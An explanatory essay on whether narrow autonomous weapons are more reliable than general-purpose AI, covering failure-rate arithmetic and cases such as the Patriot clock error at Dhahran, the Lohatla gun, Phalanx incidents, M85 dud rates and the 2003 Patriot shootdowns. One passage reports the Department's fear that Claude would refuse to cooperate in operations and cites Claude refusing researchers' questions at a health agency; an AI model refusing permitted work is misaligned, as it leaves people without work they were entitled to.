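# Are narrow autonomous weapons more reliable than general-purpose AI? How narrow and broad systems fail

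## What narrow, broad and reliable mean, and what is in dispute

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, mostly for jobs like shooting down incoming missiles, where a person would react too slowly. These weapons are narrow systems, meaning that each does one task or a small fixed set of tasks. The AI models behind today's chatbots are general-purpose. They learn from a broad mass of data, and people can use them for many tasks that their makers did not list in advance. In 2026 a dispute between an AI company and the US military raised the question of whether a general-purpose model is reliable enough to run an autonomous weapon. It also raised the older question of whether narrow systems are as reliable as they look.

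### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic, an American AI company, makes a family of general-purpose models called Claude, which US intelligence and defence agencies have used since 2024. Its terms for the military always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since that year) told the company to drop its restrictions and permit all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

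Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal on 26 February 2026 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. Amodei (2026) wrote that frontier AI systems, the most advanced general-purpose models, are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". But he called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and allowed that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". He also wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Department on making the systems more reliable, and that the Department had not accepted.

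"Not reliable enough" compares a failure rate with an acceptable one, but Amodei's statement gives neither a failure rate for Claude at any weapons task nor a rate that he would accept. The fullest public account of the private correspondence is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In that account, Anthropic bases its case on what its staff know of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and on how grave a mistake would be. A supplier who turns down business because the product isn't good enough deserves some credence, but outsiders cannot check the supplier's judgement without figures. The Department accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for publicity.

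Pete Hegseth, the Department's secretary, wrote on 27 February that it must have "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". Three days earlier, according to the same court order, he had told the company that its concerns were "understandable", but that no vendor would ever hold a veto over the Department. Its spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, denied any wish to develop "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement". They objected to a contractor deciding whether Claude could choose its own targets, but neither man claimed that it could do so safely. So the Department and Anthropic were largely answering different questions, and neither argued much about reliability.

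Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. In August the California court held one designation unlawful, as retaliation for the company's public criticism, but on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the court probably will. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and no decision had been reported by 4 December. Until Anthropic wins, contractors who rely on its models in government work remain exposed, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

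Positions have not softened. On 20 November Emil Michael, the Department's under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC that Anthropic's products were "definitely supply chain risks". The source for his words is Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost on a minor site. He also complained there of terms that forbid weapons development and battlefield management, which are much broader than the two exclusions in the court's account.

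Meanwhile, the Department is buying autonomous systems quickly. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memorandum of 30 November sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach its first operational capability.

### What US policy counts as an autonomous weapon

The American definition comes from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the current public version of a directive on autonomy in weapon systems first issued in 2012. As Horowitz (2025) summarises it in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous one is something like today's precision-guided weapons, where a person has picked the target. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official whose job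 included updating the directive, points out that no American rule requires a human "in the loop", though officials and commentators often cite one. The directive does call for senior leaders to approve some kinds of autonomous weapon.

The phrase "without human involvement" in Parnell's assurance rules out less than it seems to. Someone who switches on a weapon is involved in what follows, at least in one sense, but the weapon is still autonomous under the directive if it then finds and attacks targets by itself. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes the general problem as a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. Even a person with a button to stop the weapon may have little real control if the system is tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads to the next so fast that there is little time to intervene.

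The definition may soon change or may already have changed. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. It is unclear whether the Department met the 3 September deadline, so the 2023 definition is the safe one to use. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how a quick revision would avoid cutting back weapons testing. He described the existing procedures as meant to ensure that weapons work as intended, operate within geographical limits and allow for termination.

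The definition applies regardless of how many tasks a weapon can do or whether its software is hand-written or learned, so both narrow and broad systems can be autonomous weapons. A missile battery from the 1980s in automatic mode and a drone controlled by a language model would both qualify.

### From one task to trust

Amodei's claim covers frontier models only. It leaves open what to think of a weapon whose software does a single job, and a natural line of thought fills the gap:

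1. The system has one task.
2. So people know how it will behave.
3. So it rarely errs.
4. So commanders can trust it.

Neither side put the claim in these words. But anyone who hears that general-purpose AI is too unreliable for weapons and concludes that purpose-built weapons are fine is assuming something like it.

Each "so" relies on an unstated assumption. Having one task makes a machine's behaviour known only if the task largely determines what the machine will do in every situation it meets. Known behaviour can also be harmful. A pressure-plate landmine works in a well-understood way, but it still explodes when a farmer steps on it. And whether rare errors justify trust depends on what total the errors are measured against and how much harm each one does.

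### Three things that "narrow" can mean

People call a system narrow for at least three reasons, and they tend to come up together.

The range of tasks is the number of different things a system can do. The openness of its surroundings is the variety of situations it can meet while doing them. Internal complexity is how much physical or computational machinery lies between its inputs and outputs. Here are rough judgements of where five systems fall on those scales, some of which are debatable.

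| System | Range of tasks | Openness of surroundings | Internal complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | One: explode under pressure | High: whoever passes, for as long as the mine stays live | Very low: a plate, a fuze, a charge |
| Lift controller | Few: move the car, work the doors | Low: one shaft, fixed floors, a weight limit | Low to moderate: sensors, relays, a small program |
| Patriot air-defence system | Few: track and shoot down aircraft and missiles | High: airspace that friendly and civilian aircraft share | High: radar, software, data links, a crew |
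| Target-recognising drone | Few: find and strike certain kinds of object | Very high: ground that an enemy alters on purpose | High: a neural network with a great many learned weights |
| Language model | Very many | Very high: whatever people type in or connect to it | Very high: billions of learned weights or more |

A landmine and a lift controller both have very few tasks and fairly simple machinery, yet the lift controller is a standard example of safe automation and the landmine kills people at random years after a war. The difference is mostly in their surroundings. A building's owner controls who enters the lift, how much they weigh in total and where the car can go, but nobody controls who will walk across a mined field in ten years' time. The Patriot missile system, which shot down friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war, has about as few tasks as the lift controller, but its machinery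 is much more complex and its surroundings are much less controlled.

A dependable narrow machine and an erratic chatbot usually differ in their range of tasks, their surroundings and their machinery. If the chatbot does worse, we cannot tell from that comparison alone whether its range of tasks is the cause. A fairer comparison would vary only the number of tasks and keep the surroundings and machinery the same.

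Openness depends on where a system is used. Engineers design and test a system for certain operating conditions, meaning the surroundings and uses they had in mind, but other people decide where to deploy it. The same drone encounters far fewer unexpected conditions over an empty stretch of sea than over a town. In learned systems, this problem is usually called distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test the system and the data it receives in use. In war, adversaries cause some of that shift deliberately. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* lists camouflage, deception and electronic warfare among the ways an adversary can distort what an AI system observes. The same article reports a Ukrainian drone developer's claim that ten drones attacked Russian soldiers in 2026 after losing contact with their operators.

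The more complex a system is, the less people can learn about its behavior by inspecting it. An engineer can easily list every state of a pressure plate, but nobody can inspect a large neural network and tell what it will do with a picture it has never processed, which is why people call such systems black boxes. Michael used the phrase against Claude in the memorandum that justified the designation. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. That concession means the difficulty applies to the whole class of models, and a single-purpose drone that runs on a neural network shares much of it.

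### Failure rates and their denominators

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by a stated exposure, such as hours of operation, firings, engagements or objects seen. The rate is meaningless if the exposure isn't given, and a favorable choice of exposure can make almost any weapon look reliable.

Suppose a drone's software examines 20,000 objects on one flight, five of which are valid targets. It correctly marks all five as targets and mistakenly marks 20 other objects, and the drone attacks all 25. The failure rate per object examined is 20 in 20,000, or 0.1 per cent, so the manufacturer could truthfully advertise 99.9 per cent accuracy. The same 20 mistakes amount to a failure rate of 80 per cent per engagement (20 in 25), or 20 failures per flight. People on the ground would care about the rate per engagement or per flight.

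Longer operation and larger numbers of units also increase the expected number of errors. Suppose an air-defence unit fires in error once every 10,000 hours on average. A single unit running day and night would do so about once every fourteen months. An army running 500 of them continuously should expect an erroneous firing roughly every 20 hours.

Engineers often turn a rate into reliability, the probability that a system does what its specification calls for, for a stated time under stated conditions. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, the probability of getting through a time *t* without one is

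R(t) = e^(−λt).

For the unit above, λ is 1/10,000 per hour. Its reliability is about 99.8 per cent over a day and about 42 per cent over a year, so a reliability figure is meaningful only if it states the period it covers.

These calculations depend on a count of failures, which armed forces do not always publish. A defence bill before Congress in June 2026 would require the Department to report incidents with autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

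### Ways of failing

The formula assumes a constant rate, which suits some kinds of failure much better than others. A random fault comes from wear or chance in hardware, such as a stuck relay or a cracked bearing. It occurs at different times in identical units, so a spare is a good defence. A systematic fault is part of the design, the code or the specification, and it recurs whenever the triggering conditions do. A spare with the same software has the same fault. When one cause disables several supposedly independent parts at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

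How often a systematic fault causes failures depends on how often its trigger occurs, which depends on the system's surroundings. A flaw that appears only when two friendly aircraft cross at low altitude might never show up in ten years of exercises, then show up twice in the first week of a war. Even an accurate record of ten years without failure would therefore be a poor guide to the system's reliability in war.

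Learned systems make mostly systematic errors, because a trained network does not wear out and every copy has the same tendencies to err. According to evidence before the California court, which the government did not rebut, a deployed Claude model is static and cannot degrade or change on its own. Language models fit this description slightly less well because they usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. But training has fixed the odds, and they are the same in every copy.

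Reliability is also different from safety, which is freedom from unacceptable harm. A mine that explodes under a child has worked as specified, so it is reliable but not safe. A lift that stops between floors because a sensor has failed is unreliable, but its passengers are unhurt. Lift designers can use stopping as a safe response to failure because a stationary lift is nearly always an acceptable outcome. Weapons have no equivalent safe state. An air-defence battery that shuts itself down can't hit an airliner, but it leaves the people beneath it open to attack.

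A single error rate for a weapon therefore hides which kind of error it makes. A weapon can fail to engage a valid target, or it can commit a wrongful engagement, an attack on something that was not a valid target. Designers can usually reduce one by accepting more of the other. Suppose the drone's makers require more certainty before it strikes, and wrongful engagements fall from 20 to two, but it now misses two of its five targets. Whether that is an improvement depends on what it wrongly hit and which targets it missed. Counting all errors equally gives absurd results. A drone that never fires misses all five targets among 20,000 objects, so its error rate is 0.025 per cent, a quarter of the original drone's.

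Anthropic and the Department worried about opposite errors. Amodei feared that a model would attack the wrong people, while the Department told the D.C. Circuit it feared that a model would refuse to cooperate during active operations, which could lead to deaths. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges found the Department's concern reasonable, and found it enough that Claude could be a risk, whatever its developer intended. The evidence included Claude's refusals to answer researchers' questions at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said that agency had been using the ordinary commercial model instead of the version for national-security customers. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.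 A handful of refusals by a different version, with no count of the requests it answered, can't show how often a military version would refuse.

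## Faults inside weapons built for one task

Weapons older than machine learning are a good test of whether having one task makes a system reliable. Engineers wrote their rules by hand or built them into springs and levers, so neither breadth nor training can explain their failures. They still fail, for quite different reasons. The cases below involve a rounding error, a broken part, an order given too early and a fuze that doesn't go off.

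### A rounding error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A US Army Patriot battery was guarding the air base there, but no Patriot fired as the Scud came down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The fullest public account of why is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO staff checked the Army's explanation against the program code.

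Once a Patriot's radar has picked up something that moves like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object should be when the radar next looks. It ignores everything outside a small region, called the range gate, around that point. If the object turns up inside the gate, the computer treats it as a Scud and keeps tracking it. If the gate is in the wrong place, the computer finds nothing there and the battery doesn't fire.

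The prediction depends on the missile's speed and on the time. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second since start-up as a whole number, so the computer had to multiply the count by 1/10 to get seconds. In binary, 1/10 has no finite form, just as 1/3 has none in decimals:

1/10 = 0.0001100110011001100110011…

The computer's registers, the slots that hold numbers during a calculation, were only 24 bits long, so the later digits dropped off. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out in July 1992 that the stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰). That is too small by about 0.000000095, so the computer lost that fraction of a second at every tick. The battery had been running for about 100 hours:

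100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 ticks = 3,600,000 ticks

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 s ≈ 0.34 s

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. GAO calculated how the error grew:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

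A Patriot loses a Scud when the gate has shifted by half its width, which happens after about 20 hours. A shift of 137 metres at that point implies a gate about 275 metres across, so after 100 hours the computer was searching two and a half gate-widths away from the right place. (GAO's distances assume a Scud at about 2,000 metres per second, but its text gives 3,750 miles per hour, which is nearer 1,700. At the lower speed the final shift would be about 575 metres, still far too much.)

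### Why a partial correction made things worse

A clock that runs very slightly slow shouldn't matter for tracking, and GAO's account doesn't explain why it did. Skeel, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, noticed the gap. Tracking depends on the interval between two radar pulses. If the same slow clock times both pulses, the errors almost cancel. Write ε for 2⁻²⁰, which is about one millionth, and t₁ and t₂ for the true times of the pulses. The computer then gets

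t₂(1 − ε) − t₁(1 − ε) = (t₂ − t₁)(1 − ε).

An interval of one second comes out wrong by a millionth of a second, in which a Scud moves about two millimetres.

The Patriot's programmers had modified the software several times during the Gulf deployment to cope with fast ballistic missiles. One change added a routine that converted clock time more accurately. About half a dozen places in the program needed it, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The computer could therefore subtract a truncated time from an accurate one:

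t₂ − t₁(1 − ε) = (t₂ − t₁) + εt₁.

The extra term, εt₁, grows with the time since start-up. At 100 hours it made the calculated interval 0.34 seconds too long, which put the range gate too far along the missile's path. Using a more accurate clock in only part of the program caused a larger error than using the inaccurate clock throughout.

Skeel attributes this explanation to "further inquiries" without naming whom he asked, so the sourcing is a little weak. But something like it must be right, because an error that grows with total running time can't easily come from a program that treats both pulses alike.

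The Patriot was also used in conditions it wasn't designed for, which contributed to the failure. Its designers expected it to spend a few hours at one site in Europe and shoot at aircraft flying at up to about Mach 2. Four hours after start-up, the mismatched times would have moved the gate by only about nine metres for such a target. The crew at Dhahran left the system on for four days and faced a much faster target.

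### Why the patch came too late

On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army's Patriot project office received Israeli data showing that the gate shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. At that rate, 2.5 per cent an hour, the shift reaches the fatal 50 per cent after 20 hours. According to GAO, Army officials did not use the data to work this out because they assumed that no crew would run a Patriot for so long.

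They wrote a correction and released it on 16 February. On 21 February the project office warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack, because air and ground transport took time to arrange in a war. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) cites Army documents that put the tape carrying the software in Saudi Arabia on 24 February. Both dates can be correct if the tape took two more days to reach the battery.

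The crew could have avoided the problem without a patch by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero.

This was a systematic fault, so any Patriot with the same software and the same hours on its clock would have failed too. It also shows that an average failure rate can mislead. The chance of losing a Scud because of this fault alone rose from close to zero just after a restart to close to certain after 20 hours, so an average over all Patriot engagements would mostly reflect how often crews rebooted.

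The Patriot's overall success rate is disputed. The Army first claimed that Patriots had intercepted 80 per cent of the Scuds they engaged in Saudi Arabia, then lowered the figure to 70 per cent. Later testimony to Congress suggested that the true rate could be below 10 per cent, or even zero. If so, the Dhahran battery might well have fired at the Scud and missed even with an accurate clock. Its failure to engage a valid target was the opposite of the error in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

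### A broken part at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007 a computerised anti-aircraft gun, a twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon, fired on soldiers during an exercise at the South African army's training centre at Lohatla, killing nine and injuring 15. Many people first suspected that the computer was at fault.

The first accounts were also wrong, or at least inconsistent, about what the gun did. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) described a wildly swinging gun that emptied two 250-round magazines. Three days later the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, told parliament that the burst had lasted one-eighth of a second (Mail & Guardian, *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs*, 2007). The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) combined the two versions into a burst of that length that ended when the ammunition ran out. Firing 500 shells in that time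 would require a rate of 4,000 a second, which no such gun can reach. The minister's figure is more credible because it came later and from people with access to the gun.

The official finding came on 25 January 2008. According to Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, a board of inquiry led by a retired major general found a mechanical failure on gun number 124, where a lever for selecting the hand motor connects with the traverse, the mechanism that turns the gun sideways. A police investigation also found a mechanical error, and *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that the findings ruled out human negligence and a software glitch. Later accounts of the board's report identify the broken part as a spring pin about the size of a matchstick.

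The layout of the exercise probably caused much of the harm. Eight guns stood 20 metres apart in a row, all facing north, so a gun that swung a quarter turn would point straight along the row at the other crews. A broken pin in a gun that stood alone, or behind a solid barrier, might have hurt nobody.

The mechanical finding has held up, but people still disagree about what caused the fault. Technicians had finished repairing the gun immediately before the accident. Some critics blamed poor training and safety procedures. MountainRunner's *Robot kills 9, injuries 14*, a blog post from the time, quotes a press claim that the arms agency's year-by-year funding had led to rushed programmes, possibly with "major shortcuts" in testing the gun's upgrades. The army alleged that the manufacturer had kept the weakness secret.

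That allegation matters beyond the question of blame, because a pin design that tends to shear would be a systematic fault, whereas ordinary wear in one pin would be a random one. The South African National Defence Union, which represents soldiers, was worried about a systematic fault. It asked the military to withdraw all similar weapons until independent ballistic experts had certified them, according to Sowetan's *Doubts over weapons safety* (2007).

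If the official finding is right, a pin caused the failure at Lohatla, and a gun with no computer could fail in the same way. Lohatla is still often described as a killer robot incident.

### The wrong object in the gun's sights

The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20 mm gun that ships carry as a last defence against incoming missiles. It can search for, track and fire at targets by itself when its crew sets it to automatic. On 4 June 1996, in an exercise west of Hawaii, the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* was supposed to fire its Phalanx at a target towed by an American A-6E Intruder attack aircraft, but the gun shot down the Intruder instead. Both aviators ejected, and a boat from the destroyer rescued them.

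A Japanese navy official first suggested a mechanical problem, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996). Japan's investigation later blamed the crew, according to the same newspaper's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). The investigation concluded that the gunnery officer ordered the gun to fire before anyone had contacted the plane to confirm its position, and it faulted the captain for missing the mistake.

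The *Yugiri* incident is a weak example of a machine fault, though people sometimes cite it as one. A Phalanx of that period could not tell friend from enemy. It checked whether an object was approaching, whether the object could still hit the ship, and whether its speed fell within set limits. An aircraft flying towards the ship at 340 knots can pass all three checks. The gun probably met its specification, and only the crew could distinguish the target from the plane towing it.

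The time they had to do so depends on the length of the tow cable, and the two governments gave very different figures. According to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, US officials put the target about 2.5 miles behind the jet, while a Japanese defence official said the cable was 100 metres long. At 340 knots, the longer cable leaves 23 seconds between the plane and the target. The shorter one leaves about 0.6 seconds, in which the gun fires nearly 30 rounds. If the Japanese figure is correct, it's hard to see how any crew could have made the exercise safe by timing alone.

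A better example of a gun locking on to the wrong object occurred on 25 February 1991, the day of the Dhahran attack. The battleship USS *Missouri* had released chaff, material that decoys radar-guided missiles. A Phalanx in automatic mode on the frigate USS *Jarrett*, two to three miles away, fired a burst at the chaff. About four rounds hit the *Missouri*, causing no casualties. The US Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* describes this as a malfunction that happened "for some reason". But chaff is designed to look like a target on radar, so the gun may have been working normally.

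The sources give different causes for the episode. In the Department's account, a real Iraqi missile was in the air. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles in Intense Desert Storm Video* places the shooting later that afternoon, after another ship mistook smoke from a burning oil well for a missile launch. In that account, the false alarm led one crew to launch a decoy, and a friendly gun fired at it.

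In an earlier, deadlier accident in 1989, a Phalanx on USS *El Paso* destroyed a target drone during an exercise, then fired again at the falling wreck because it still looked enough like an approaching threat. The rounds struck the bridge of USS *Iwo Jima* and killed an officer.

These accidents aren't enough to calculate a failure rate, because the published accounts don't give the number of firings or hours of operation. The Phalanx has been in service since 1980, on American ships and those of about 15 other navies, so a handful of accidents could mean a very low rate per hour in automatic mode. The rate per live engagement could be much higher, because a Phalanx rarely has anything to shoot at. At Lohatla, one gun in eight failed on the day of the accident, but that doesn't show how often such guns fail.

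### Dud rates in a very simple weapon

Submunitions are small bombs that a shell or rocket scatters over an area. Armies use them in large numbers, so their failure rate is easier to measure. The Israeli-made M85 arms as it falls and should explode on impact. It has no radar, computer or program. A newer version has a self-destruct mechanism that should set off the charge if the impact fuze fails. If both fail, the bomblet stays on the ground as a dud and can kill anyone who disturbs it.

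The producers' tests of the M85 showed failure rates as low as 1 per cent, according to Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears mines and opposes cluster munitions. Those results persuaded many countries, including Norway, to buy it. Norwegian trials in 2006 also found a rate just above 1 per cent. Israel then used M85s in southern Lebanon in that summer's war, and people could check the ground for ones that had failed to explode.

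In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) examined how the bomblet performed in combat in Lebanon. According to Norwegian People's Aid's summary, they concluded that the failure rate was higher than expected and likely around 10 per cent, about ten times the test result. A clearance official quoted in *Lebanon*, an Inter Press Service story, put the average at 6 per cent or more. Human Rights Watch's *Flooding South Lebanon* gives 25 per cent, but this is an estimate by clearance experts for many types of Israeli submunition, so it isn't directly comparable with the makers' 1 per cent for the M85.

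Norwegian People's Aid wants these weapons banned, so its numbers deserve some of the same suspicion as the makers' numbers. But Dullum was chief scientist at Norway's own defence research institute, and Norway owned M85s. A bigger worry is that clearance teams can count duds directly but usually have to estimate how many bomblets an army fired. Errors in that estimate may explain the difference between 6 and 10 per cent, but they would less easily explain the difference between 1 and 10 per cent.

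Age may be part of the explanation. The bomblets in the Norwegian trials were eight or nine years old, and those fired in Lebanon were six or seven years older. The backup mechanism may also have been less independent than it looked. Suppose the impact fuze and the self-destruct mechanism each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, one bomblet in a hundred becomes a dud. But if a bomblet doesn't arm properly as it falls, both mechanisms may fail together, a common-cause failure. The dud rate would then be much closer to one in ten.

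An artillery shell carries 49 or 63 M85s, according to Human Rights Watch, so even a low failure rate leaves many duds when many shells are fired. With 49 per shell, a failure rate of 1 per cent leaves about one dud for every two shells, and a rate of 10 per cent leaves about five duds per shell. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of re-release*, which accompanied a new edition of the study, estimates that if only 1 per cent of the submunitions used over southern Lebanon in 2006 had failed, roughly 40,000 duds would still have remained.

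The same notice rejects the claim that a submunition can have a failure rate of 1 per cent in combat. A study of one model can't support so broad a conclusion, but it does give buyers a good reason to ask for combat data before they believe such a figure.

A maker can also lower the reported failure rate by changing what counts as a failure. Some figures include only "dangerous" duds, meaning those that have armed, and leave out unarmed ones as harmless. Norwegian People's Aid's *Dangerous dud rate* describes how testers put unarmed duds from the Norwegian trials into concrete mixers to imitate rough handling. In these tests, 19.4 per cent of the M85 duds and 35 per cent of a German type exploded, and 32 mixers were destroyed.

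## How automated air defences misidentify aircraft

The crew or computer of an air-defence system must distinguish enemy aircraft from friendly and civilian ones before launching a missile. This is harder than the task of an M85 bomblet, which explodes on whatever it lands on and doesn't have to identify a target. Air defences can misidentify aircraft even when no part has broken and the program runs exactly as written. Since 1988, American air-defence crews and their equipment have misidentified and shot down an Iranian airliner, a British fighter-bomber and two American fighters.

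### From radar echo to launch

An engagement has roughly six steps:

1. Detection: a radar picks up an echo.
2. Tracking: a computer links successive echoes into a track, which has a number, a position, a speed and a height.
3. Classification: the computer or an operator judges what kind of object it is, usually from how it moves.
4. Friend-or-foe query: the system transmits a coded signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder should send back the right code. Armed forces call this IFF, for identification friend or foe.
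5. Decision: a person or the computer chooses whether to engage.
6. Launch: the missile flies out, and operators may still be able to abort it.

Later steps tend not to correct an early mistake. For instance, if the computer creates a track where there is no object, nothing answers the friend-or-foe query, and the lack of a reply makes the track look more hostile.

Failure to answer an identification query is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile. A friendly aircraft may have a faulty transponder, or the equipment that sent the query may be faulty. Suppose 1,000 friendly aircraft and two enemy aircraft fly past a battery in a month, and the query fails for only 1 per cent of the friendly ones. Ten friendly aircraft and both enemy aircraft then give no answer. If the crew shot at every aircraft that failed to answer, five out of six targets would be friendly.

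In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The choice of mode matters most when the crew is confused or slow, because in automatic mode the system will fire if they do nothing.

### Rules written for a different war

The rules behind the Patriot's automatic mode are older than the Patriot. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on the system in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he recalls an engineer at the main contractor telling him that the rules were adapted from the logic in Safeguard, an American defence against ballistic missiles that was briefly in service in the 1970s.

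Once a Safeguard crew gave the go-ahead, the computer ran most of the battle. Hawley thinks that was reasonable for a nuclear war at the edge of space, because almost nothing friendly flies there and a missed warhead could destroy a city, so some mistaken launches were acceptable. The Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where the sky is crowded and radar tracks are often ambiguous.

Hawley calls the Patriot's rules "brittle", meaning that they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Such rules use a few measurements to classify every object, even one that fits no category well. A fast aircraft heading towards a radar can look much like a missile built to destroy radars. A rule with two possible outputs still returns one of them in such a case, where an experienced operator might hesitate and look for more evidence.

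The move from Safeguard to Patriot is a rare case in which a weapon's surroundings changed greatly while its tasks remained few and its firing logic remained similar. The radar and missiles also changed, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that firing logic that is good enough in empty space can be dangerous in busy airspace, even if the system's job is no broader.

The Army seems to have understood this at first. When it fielded the Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. During the 1991 Gulf War, Scuds arrived too fast for operators to handle each step, so crews switched to automatic. Hawley heard of close calls with friendly aircraft, but the Army left the war with great confidence in the automatic mode, despite the failure at Dhahran. It then reduced the training and experience of its Patriot crews.

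Hawley warned against this course in a paper he wrote in 1992. He says a member of the team that investigated the 2003 accidents later told him that the paper had predicted everything. This account favours Hawley, and the paper was not formally published until 2005, after the accidents. But other people had also noticed parts of the problem.

### The Patriot in 2003

On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado and killed both crew members. The system had misidentified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the rules allowed a battery to defend itself against those. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to a British inquiry cited in *Machine Failing*, political scientist Jeffrey Ding's study of how software contributes to military accidents.

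The friend-or-foe query should have caught the mistake, but the Tornado's transponder failed to identify the aircraft as friendly. The American crew also seems to have lacked enough training and a piece of equipment that might have prevented the shootdown, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*.

The Tornado's crew died from a combination of systematic faults, at least two of which were already known. Testers had found before the war that a Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but Ding reports that nobody corrected the fault or covered it in operators' training. The query equipment had also performed poorly in training exercises. A task force of the Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, wrote in 2005 that it "remains puzzled" about why this had never led to a proper fix.

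Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The Patriot didn't launch anything, but the pilot fired a missile at the battery and destroyed it. Nobody was hurt. According to Ding, Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots were afraid to fly in airspace the system covered. A false alarm can therefore do harm even if the crew never acts on it, because the targeted pilot may shoot first.

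About a week later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Commanders had tried to prevent a repeat of the Tornado accident by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready, which was supposed to give people a chance to check the target again.

The radars then reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference, and Ding explains that Patriot radars close to each other could produce such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries below him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Near the end of the flight,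 the interceptor's own seeker searched for the missile and picked up the F/A-18 instead.

The standby rule had added a human decision, but it tied that decision to an ordinary readiness order, which now also worked as an order to fire. The director either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. Hawley complains more generally that the automatic mode was nearly all-or-nothing. Operators had few points at which they could influence an engagement while leaving the rest to the computer, so commanders who wanted more control had to improvise.

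### Two in 11, or three in 12

Hawley counts two shootdowns of friendly aircraft among 11 "ballistic missile engagements" in the war (18 per cent). Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents among 12 engagements (25 per cent). The F-16 incident, in which no Patriot fired, probably explains the difference. Removing it from both of Ding's numbers leaves two in 11. Hawley's label for the 11 can't be quite right, though, because by his own account the battery that hit the Tornado was responding to a supposed anti-radiation missile, not a ballistic one.

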